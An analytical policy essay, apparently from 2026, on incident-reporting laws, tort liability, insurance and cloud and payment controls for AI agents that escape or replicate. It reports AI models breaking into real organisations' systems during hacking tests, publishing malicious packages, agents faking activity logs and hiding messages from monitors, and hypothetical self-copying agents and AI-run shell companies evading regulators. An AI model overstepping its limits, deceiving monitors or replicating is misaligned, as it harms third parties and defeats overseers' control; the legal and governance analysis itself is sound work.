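On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic started checking its hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, in which Anthropic had found three incidents by 24 July. In each, Claude was supposed to find secret text on a fictional network, but the misconfigured test environment let it reach the internet.

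Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. None of the models exfiltrated itself.

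Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The first search was incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity.

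California's SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of the four incidents, and it may not have applied at all. The law only encourages reports on models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, and IT之家 reported remarks by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below that threshold. If the models in these incidents were above it, the incidents still would not meet three of the law's four definitions, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

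The remaining possibility is deception. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, and concluded that their reasoning was biased and their actions reckless. It found weak evidence that Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation did not match its internal state. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the attack because the model's written reasoning was persuasive. A prosecutor could call this deception, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

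If the deception rule had applied, the report on the July discoveries would have been due on 8 August. Anthropic published the fuller analysis more than three weeks later. If the duty to report depends on why a model misbehaved, its developer cannot reliably decide within 15 days whether to report.

**New York.** The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the same definitions would probably have excluded the incidents anyway. If any had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report it by 27 July, 72 hours after identifying all three. A regulator could have argued that the deadline was 26 July, because Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests on 23 July after seeing signs of internet access.

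**European Union.** Anthropic has signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Breaking into three organisations' live systems is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, so the code's deadline for a first report would have been 29 July. The public account came out a day later, so Anthropic would have needed to report to the AI Office before then.

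Anthropic would have had reasonable objections. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act, even though its signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life. The Commission also could not fine anyone until 2 August. The January incident, which Anthropic found after that power began, would be a better test of the duty, but the testing exemption would still be in dispute.

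OpenAI's incident fits the American definition of deception more closely. Mission Local reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear way to subvert monitoring. A Californian official told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", but METR's findings came out later that month. Even with those findings, the state could say that the attack did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

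### Late discovery, false alarms and secrecy

California's and New York's deadlines differ by 12 days. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of the July cases and about seven to discover the one from January. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because no deadline starts until the developer looks at its records. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its tests as they ran would have helped it find the problem sooner.

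American rules on health records offer a partial remedy. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, a developer could not gain more time to report by leaving its logs unread. But if the rule also punished developers that searched old records and reported what they found, it would discourage searches like Anthropic's. A developer that finds an old incident itself and reports it promptly should therefore face no penalty for lateness, though the penalty would still apply if somebody else found the incident first.

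A broad duty can also produce too many reports. After the EU's 72-hour rule for personal data breaches took effect in 2018, the British data regulator received about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them about breaches that did not need reporting. Reporting every flag from an automatic scan would be far worse. Anthropic's initial scan raised about 2.3 million flags for every real incident, so a regulator that received them all would learn almost nothing. Requiring a report only when a person has good reason to believe an incident has occurred would remove nearly all of these flags. The number of real incidents seems manageable, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

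Secrecy is harder to get right. Incident reports in California and New York are exempt from public-records requests. Officials may share them with other parts of government and must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, any detailed description of an incident may identify the company, so the published version is likely to be vague. The reports themselves may also contain little detail, since California's form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The EU code, by contrast, requires the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

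Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had sent the same facts to California in confidence, Anthropic and the affected organisations might still not know about intrusions that began in January. But voluntary publication is unreliable. Although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, it limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Mission Local also describes a May incident in which agents took over a German website. That incident became public only when Reuters connected it to OpenAI.

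### Evidence from data breaches and aviation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries and treats near misses, voluntary channels and learning after a report as separate design choices. Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. Pilots have sent NASA more than two million reports, and flying has become much safer, but nobody can separate the effect of these reports from the effects of better aircraft, training and radar.

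There is better evidence of the effect of data breach laws than of aviation reporting, whose effect has not been measured. American states adopted breach laws at different times from 2003 onwards, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest amount, about 6 per cent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no significant effect.

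These laws can work because the warning goes to people who can act on it, for example by closing an account. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require anyone to warn a computer's owner when a model has broken into it. Ordinary breach laws may not get the owner a warning either, because they generally require the organisation that holds the personal data to notify its customers, and that organisation may not know about the intrusion. Anthropic's warning on 27 July was therefore probably more useful to the organisations it reached than a report to a state agency would have been.

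An AI statute could borrow the warning to victims from breach laws and the collection of near misses from aviation:

> **Illustration**
>
> (12) A developer or operator must notify the regulator within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one of its AI systems has replicated without authorisation or entered a computer outside a test without the owner's permission, or that anyone or anything has moved its unpublished weights without permission. The duty applies even if nobody has suffered harm. The developer or operator must also promptly warn the owner of any affected computer and explain the causes to the regulator within 60 days.
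>
> (13) The 72 hours start no later than the day on which a reasonable review of records would have revealed the event. A developer or operator that finds the event itself and reports it within 72 hours of finding it faces no penalty for lateness. The regulator must send the causes to other developers within 30 days of learning them, without naming the source.

Paragraph (12) would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents, because Claude entered real computers outside the test. It would also cover a quiet theft of weights, but not a model's failed attempt to copy itself inside a sealed test, which paragraph (9) already covers. The regulator would sometimes have to delay telling other developers about a weakness until the owner of the faulty software fixed it.

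California may move in this direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In November the state's review recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The narrow definitions remain the law until the legislature changes them.

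## Liability when an agent escapes its operator

Even if an escape is reported, the people it harms can recover their losses only by finding a person or company that the law holds responsible. Finding one gets harder with every copy the agent makes.

Suppose the import firm built its invoice agent from a free open-weight model and a harness it bought from a programmer. The agent rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there. That copy makes another, which makes a third, each on a new rented server. The firm notices an odd bill and wipes the server it knows about, but doesn't look for others. Two months later, the third-generation copy is still chasing the firm's debts. It breaks into the computer of a baker who disputes an invoice, and locks the machine to force him to pay. The computer also controls his freezers, so stock worth $30,000 spoils. He loses $50,000 in orders while the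 shop is closed, and pays $2,000 to recover family photographs.

### Negligence

The baker could sue the firm for negligence. He would have to prove that the firm owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person would, and that this failure caused his loss.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. American courts can compare the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size, a method from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. If a search for other servers would have cost $500, and there was a 1 per cent chance that a surviving copy would cause an $82,000 loss, the firm should have searched, because the expected loss of $820 was more than the cost of the search.

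Causation is harder to establish. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that an American claim can fail if the carelessness led to an unforeseeable type of injury, caused harm through an unexpected chain of events, or hurt someone outside the foreseeable zone of risk. The firm would describe the event narrowly and say that nobody could have predicted that a copy three generations on would spoil a baker's stock. The baker would describe it broadly, as a debt-collecting agent that went too far. Abungu writes that Herbosch (2025) would accept the broad description, because *Liability for AI Agents* argues that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable.

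Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, would relax the test at an earlier stage, when a judge decides whether the defendant owed any duty. In states that still rely on foreseeability at that stage, judges would treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the particular facts when deciding on carelessness and causation. The proposal favours victims because developers choose designs whose behaviour is hard to predict in order to get better performance. Abungu suggests that developers could use more transparent methods, such as decision trees. That is unconvincing for an agent that has to read and answer email, which no decision tree could do. But the argument from choice still holds, because a developer can decide not to sell a product whose behaviour it knows it cannot predict.

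The proposal would not help the baker, because it covers only personal injury and claims against developers. The experiments of 2026 might help him more. A developer could plausibly have called replication unforeseeable in 2023, but that claim is hardly plausible after Palisade's tests, the adaptive worm and the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Older forms of strict liability

Under strict liability, the baker would have to prove that the agent caused his loss, but not that anyone was careless. Courts have long applied strict liability to some dangerous things that get out of control.

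The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held him liable although he had not been careless himself. The original rule covered anything a person brings onto land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes". Later cases narrowed the rule, so the thing must now be exceptionally dangerous, the use of the land must be extraordinary, and the escape must damage someone else's land or property on it. The type of damage must also be foreseeable. In 1994 a tannery avoided liability because nobody could have foreseen that its spilt solvent would pollute a water supply more than a mile away.

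The baker would probably lose under the rule in *Rylands*. The firm kept its agent on a rented server rather than on land it controlled, and a court would probably regard chasing invoices as an ordinary activity. He would also still have to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

The rules on animals fit escaped agents better. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a keeper is strictly liable for damage by an animal of a dangerous species, meaning one that is not commonly domesticated in Britain and is likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. A tiger's keeper is liable even if that tiger has never hurt anyone. For an ordinary species such as dogs, liability generally depends on whether the keeper knew of the individual animal's dangerous traits. An AI statute could make the same division, holding operators strictly liable for any model that can replicate, but for a weaker model only if they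 knew it had tried to replicate.

The Act also provides that a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper. The import firm would therefore stay responsible for an escaped agent. But the third-generation copy resembles a cub born in the wild, which the keeper never possessed, so a statute would have to mention later generations explicitly.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes these as uncommon activities that can create large risks to others even when people take care. The rule, as usually stated, requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, and covers only physical harm. The spoiled stock would count as physical harm, but an invoice agent is an increasingly common tool, and its owner can greatly reduce the risk with a spending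 limit. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply the rule to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling would have prevented the leak. The baker would have a better argument against a developer that released a model it knew could spread, if the developer could not have made the release safe.

### The European Union's new product rules

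The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out new rules on defective products that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

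If the baker lives in the EU, he could sue the import firm, because EU law counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The programmer who sold the harness could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the baker can claim the full amount from either, and neither can reduce its liability by pointing to a third party's actions.

The directive also makes his case easier to prove. If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the defendants to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that he has shown to be likely. Defendants can rebut the presumption, and they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

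But the baker could claim only $2,000 of his $82,000, for the photographs. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so he gets nothing for the stock or the orders he lost with it. It does not cover purely financial loss either. He can claim for the photographs only because he is an individual, so a bakery run as a company could claim nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about agents that lose their customers' money.

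The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes model weights would probably qualify. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services might not, since the directive treats free products as commercial if a business supplies them in the course of its trade.

The rules cover only products that reach the market, or that a business first uses, after 8 December 2026, so they don't apply to the Qwen models that Palisade tested in May. Some countries are also late in adopting them. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria legislates, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

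Victims whose losses fall outside the directive must use national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make such claims against AI companies easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

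### California's AB 316 and bills in Congress

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot use the likely defence that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026). A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024 from Air Canada, whose chatbot had given wrong information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites that case as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as responsible for itself.

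AB 316 does not create strict liability. It would stop the import firm from defending itself by blaming the copy, but the firm could still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm the copy caused was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was to blame.

In America, suing over a defective product has less advantage over suing for negligence than it might seem. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 the leading guidance for judges has tested a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

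Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about their models. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

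A court may address the question sooner. In September 2026 a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Several attorneys general are also investigating the attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may help the company defend itself.

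### Dividing responsibility

Several people and companies contributed to the baker's loss, a situation the think tank interface calls the "many hands" problem. The table shows one possible way to divide liability, based on what each could have done to prevent the loss.

| Party | What it could have done | Suggested liability |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Limit the agent's spending, keep logs, search for copies | Strict, for copies of every generation |
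| Developer of a closed model | Test the model, monitor its use, protect the weights | Strict if the weights escape; otherwise for defects |
| Publisher of open weights | Test the model before release | For skipping required tests or releasing without required consent |
| Harness author | Build in limits on copying | For selling a harness without basic limits, or designing one to spread |
| Host | Close the account when warned | For ignoring a credible warning |

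The deployer should be first in line for liability because it chose to run the agent, gained from its work and had the best chance to limit it. Existing law gives this some support. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it through the rules that make employers answer for employees. An employer is generally liable when an employee does an authorised job in an unauthorised way, and the copy that locked the baker's computer was collecting the firm's debts. The firm could reply that it never employed the copies, so a statute should settle that point.

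Strict liability would be hardest on publishers of open weights. They cannot charge for the risk when strangers use their models, and one bad deployer among thousands could ruin them. Many would stop publishing. Liability for skipping required tests would burden them less and still give them a reason to check whether a model can replicate before they release it. The baker would have no claim against a careful publisher, but he would still have one against the firm.

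Hosts have even less reason to bear strict liability, since a rented server is an ordinary service. Lawmakers can impose separate regulatory duties on them. The specimen clause could add:

> **Illustration**
>
> (14) An operator is liable, without proof of carelessness, for loss that its AI system causes through unauthorised replication. This includes financial loss, lost data and loss caused by a copy of any generation. It is no defence that the loss was unforeseeable. A developer whose breach of paragraph (6), (7) or (10) contributed to the loss is also liable for all of it.

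Under this paragraph, the baker could recover the full $82,000 from the firm, if the firm has it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further and make liability the main tool of AI policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that strict liability would make them pay. Weil also argues that courts could apply strict liability more easily than negligence, because they would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a new and technical field, and that it would give developers a reason to research better safeguards, whereas negligence requires them only to use established ones.

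The difficulty is a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it. Weil's answer is to charge for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident shows that things could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is

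0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

Weil admits that current law is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. His example has a ratio of 200 to 1, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but the limit on ratios is harder to change because it comes from the Constitution.

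The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risk before anything has gone wrong. That is true, but a regulator can order a test without putting a number on the danger, whereas under Weil's formula, if the jury's estimate is ten times too high, so is the award.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely, as Weil concedes in a LessWrong discussion, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would base punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For replication, that would mean higher damages for an accident that better containment would have prevented than for one caused by a clumsy debt-collection message.

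Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the liability rule for developing and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models that most AI systems run on. Negligence is probably the better rule for publishing weights, but it suits escapes less well because victims would have to establish what a distant company knew about a copy it never saw.

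### Proving whose copy did the harm

*How to Count AIs* separates two tasks: connecting an AI's action to a human, and telling one AI agent from another. Compensation requires only the first task. The baker does not have to show whether the second or third copy locked his computer, because both came from the firm's agent.

Connecting the copy to the firm could still be hard. Thousands of businesses may run the same open model, so investigators could not tell from its weights who started a particular copy. They would have to look at the harness, instructions, payment records and login details. In this case the disputed invoice leads to the firm. If the copy had moved on to selling bookkeeping and deleted its old instructions, investigators might find nothing linking it to the firm.

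Identical copies make a defect easier to prove. Under the EU directive's preamble, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Two agents with the same weights and harness fit that description well, unless one has rewritten its harness.

American courts have sometimes divided liability when victims could not identify who harmed them. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Dividing the baker's loss among everyone who runs the same model would be much less fair, because most of those operators never let an agent escape.

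### Companies run by AI

A copy that owned a company could make it even harder to find a defendant. Markovic reports on a December 2026 paper in which Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute discuss "machine corporations", or M-corps, which are companies run by AI. They describe thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the action in court, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

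People have used this method without AI. In a 1966 New York case, a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the court refused to hold him personally liable on the claim as presented. Software that can copy itself could set up thousands of such companies and run them all at once.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that fines would not deter an M-corp as well as they deter people. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million, the fine is $5 million, and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. The expected fine is $500,000, so breaking the rule pays. A human manager also has to consider prison. An M-corp with only $50,000 in its account has even less to lose, because it could never pay the fine.

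These companies are already partly possible. Gervais and Nay write that AI systems can lawfully operate limited liability companies in several American states, and Markovic reports that a draft Delaware bill to let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that Argentina's proposal for "non-human corporations" still requires a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

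*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that there is less reason to worry, because a government can dissolve any company it has created. But dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that ran it, and the software could start another company in a different country the same day.

*How to Count AIs* recommends AI-run companies as a way to make AI accountable. Every "A-corp" would have identifiable human owners, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate traceable to them. An A-corp would also hold its own money, so the AI running it would have a reason to avoid damages. That works only if the company has enough money to lose and the AI cannot abandon it. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from accepting payment to fill that role in name only.

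The requirement is still worth having because it gives a victim someone to sue. A legislature should add a minimum amount of insurance for each company, so that splitting one business into a thousand companies would require a thousand policies.

### Insurance or a compensation fund

Insolvency weakens deterrence as well as compensation. Suppose a firm with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the firm can lose no more than $200,000, so its own expected loss is $2,000. It would not spend $5,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk.

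Compulsory insurance can correct this if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer that had to cover the whole $10 million would charge far more than $5,000, or insist on the safeguard. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models, and would bar a developer from deploying its model if it could neither buy a policy nor set aside enough capital.

Insurers may not want to cover harm from escaped agents. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes their uncertainty over foreseeability and causation when agents behave unexpectedly. If agents replicate, losses may also come all at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year, can expect about ten claims that year if the clients' accidents are unrelated, but one spreading agent could produce hundreds in a week. Insurers would cap what they pay, and a policy cannot help when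 nobody knows whose agent caused the loss.

A compensation fund can fill those gaps. British motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. An untraceable copy is much like a hit-and-run driver. The EU directive allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover from anyone liable. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also proposes a fund, but it would spend part of any punitive damages on AI safety.

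A fund has its own drawback. If every developer pays the same levy, careful ones subsidise careless ones, so the levy should rise with a model's measured ability to replicate. The specimen clause could end its treatment of liability with:

> **Illustration**
>
> (15) Anyone who operates an agent built on a model capable of replication must have insurance against liability under paragraph (14). A fund must compensate victims if nobody can trace the operator, or if neither the operator nor its insurer can pay. Developers and insurers pay into the fund according to risk, and the fund may recover what it pays from anyone liable.

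Paragraph (4) is so broad that this would affect many small businesses, but developers and cloud companies could include the cover in their prices, as car rental companies do.

Insurance and a fund together would probably have compensated the baker, but neither could cover a catastrophe that also bankrupted the insurers. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power companies to insure themselves against accidents up to a limit and leaves the public to bear most of the risk above it. Weil rejects that model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, and that limiting liability would weaken developers' incentive to find out.

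## Using cloud and payment providers to enforce the rules

Insurance and compensation funds pay out only after harm occurs, but hosting and payment companies may be able to act sooner. An AI agent that covers its own expenses needs someone to rent it a computer and someone to process its payments. Both can keep records, refuse a customer or stop serving one.

A legislature could ask cloud and payment providers to identify their customers, link each agent to a responsible person, watch for agents that pay for their own copies, suspend service, preserve evidence and warn one another. Existing law and proposals deal mostly with identification.

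### Identifying the customer

Long before replicating agents became a concern, governments wanted cloud companies to check their customers' identities. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers to make their traffic look domestic, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to propose identification rules, which it did in January 2024.

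*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, would require American cloud providers to record every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses. They would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controls a customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Each provider could choose its own method, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was, and would have to keep records of the check for two years.

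Suppose the invoice agent's copy applies for a server and gives a name and an Ohio address. The provider would record them but would not have to verify them, because the customer appears to be American. The Bureau asked commenters whether the recorded details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. A replication rule should not depend on the customer's stated nationality, because an agent can claim whichever one faces the fewest checks.

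The AI provisions of the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers relied on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed. The department does not appear to have issued a final version since.

Commerce has since adopted a narrower rule through its chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. Data centres must check who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement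 applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals roughly 760 H100 processors, at about 15,800 units each. Palisade's larger Qwen model needs two H100s, so about 380 copies could run for these companies before the requirement applied. The requirement does not cover other customers.

Researchers have also concentrated on large users. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes checks above a computing threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers supply computing power above a threshold only to customers they had verified. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends checking a few large companies thoroughly instead of checking customers widely. Focusing on large users makes sense for training frontier models, which few companies can afford. A replicating agent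 rents one or two processors at a time, so a replication rule would need a much lower threshold and would cover far more customers.

Identity checks at that scale would have to be cheap, which would make them easier to fool. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that in 2024 websites already claimed to use neural networks to produce convincing photographs of fake identity cards. A regulator should therefore not assume that current models will fail identity checks just because the models AISI tested in 2025 did.

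### Linking the agent to a person

Knowing the customer is not enough if the customer runs hundreds of agents or lets other people run them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, an agent's internet phone calls could carry the identity of the person who controls it. A provider could keep the identity private and reveal it only for legal action.

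China has built a national system along these lines. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it splits the information needed to identify the person behind an agent between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs, while the State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but not to a person. Platforms and other businesses get neither half, and a legal authority has to compel both bodies to get a name. He, Shan and colleagues, who work for organisations involved in the system, admit that this separation is institutional, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026 and had no results to report.

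A similar design, *Binding Agent ID* (2025), puts the register on a blockchain and uses cryptography to confirm that the owner has passed an identity check without revealing who the owner is.

All such schemes are vulnerable to copying. Each agent in the Chinese system signs its actions with a secret key. If the invoice agent copied its key along with its other files, a service could not tell the two agents apart. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that nobody can enforce a unique identity for each running agent without tying that identity to hardware, such as a chip that never releases the key. With such a chip, the copy would start without a key, and any service that required one could turn it away. But the Chinese system lets services that do not need accountability accept agents without proof of identity, so the copy could still use those services.

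A shared key still helps investigators find the operator. If the copy signs its actions with the original's key, investigators can trace those actions to the import firm.

### Following the money

Banks already have many of the duties a replication rule might impose. American banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. But these rules are meant to find criminal money, and an AI copy that earns honest fees for bookkeeping and spends them on a server gives a bank little reason for suspicion. It would also take three to seven months to spend $5,000 renting a single A100 processor. Banks are therefore more useful for keeping agents from opening accounts than for spotting them afterwards.

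American officials are revising these duties. Perkins Coie, a law firm, reports that the Treasury's financial crime office proposed changes to anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. An executive order in May told the Treasury and financial regulators to consider stronger identification rules by mid-November, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The order's concerns include fraud, sanctions evasion and foreign consular identity cards. Stricter document checks would also make it harder for an AI agent to open an account with forged documents.

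An agent that cannot open a bank account can use cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its money, and that nobody can disable the wallet. Some companies already sell inference and servers for cryptocurrency.

Stablecoins, tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, are easier to control than Bitcoin because a company issues them. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act to regulate these issuers, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. In June 2026 five agencies proposed that issuers verify the identity of account holders, according to RegAlert's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). An agent could avoid this check by accepting stablecoins from a client without opening an account with the issuer. The issuer could still freeze the tokens, as Circle and Tether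 already do in sanctions cases. Bitcoin has no issuer, so regulators would have to rely on the exchanges that convert it and the hosts that accept it.

Companies have also begun to write technical standards for payments by AI agents, although these do not impose legal duties. Qu and colleagues mention Google's AP2, which can record a user's signed permission for a purchase, and x402, which lets software pay for a web service as part of its request. An x402 payment alone shows only which wallet paid. A legislature could require hosts to get a record of permission before they accept an automated payment, which would link each new server to a person.

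How many copies a freeze can stop depends on how they share money. Freezing a wallet that all the copies draw on could stop every copy that has no other funds, but if each copy has its own wallet, a freeze stops only one. Qu and colleagues also describe copies that keep private wallets but send part of their surplus to the developer, which leaves a trail to a person. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Payment controls should therefore work best against people who release replicators for profit, and worst against those who release them as an experiment and want no money from them.

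### Spotting a copy that pays for itself

A hosting provider could look for an account that uses one server to rent another, sends the new server a model and instructions, and pays for both with the first server's earnings. Dogariu and Pouwelse's Bitcoin-funded servers behaved much like this in simulation.

Ordinary businesses do similar things when they grow. Suppose a host has 100,000 agent accounts and one belongs to a replicator. Its detector catches 90 per cent of replicators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other accounts. On average it will produce

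1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms and 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

That is 1,111 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged account has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of belonging to the replicator.

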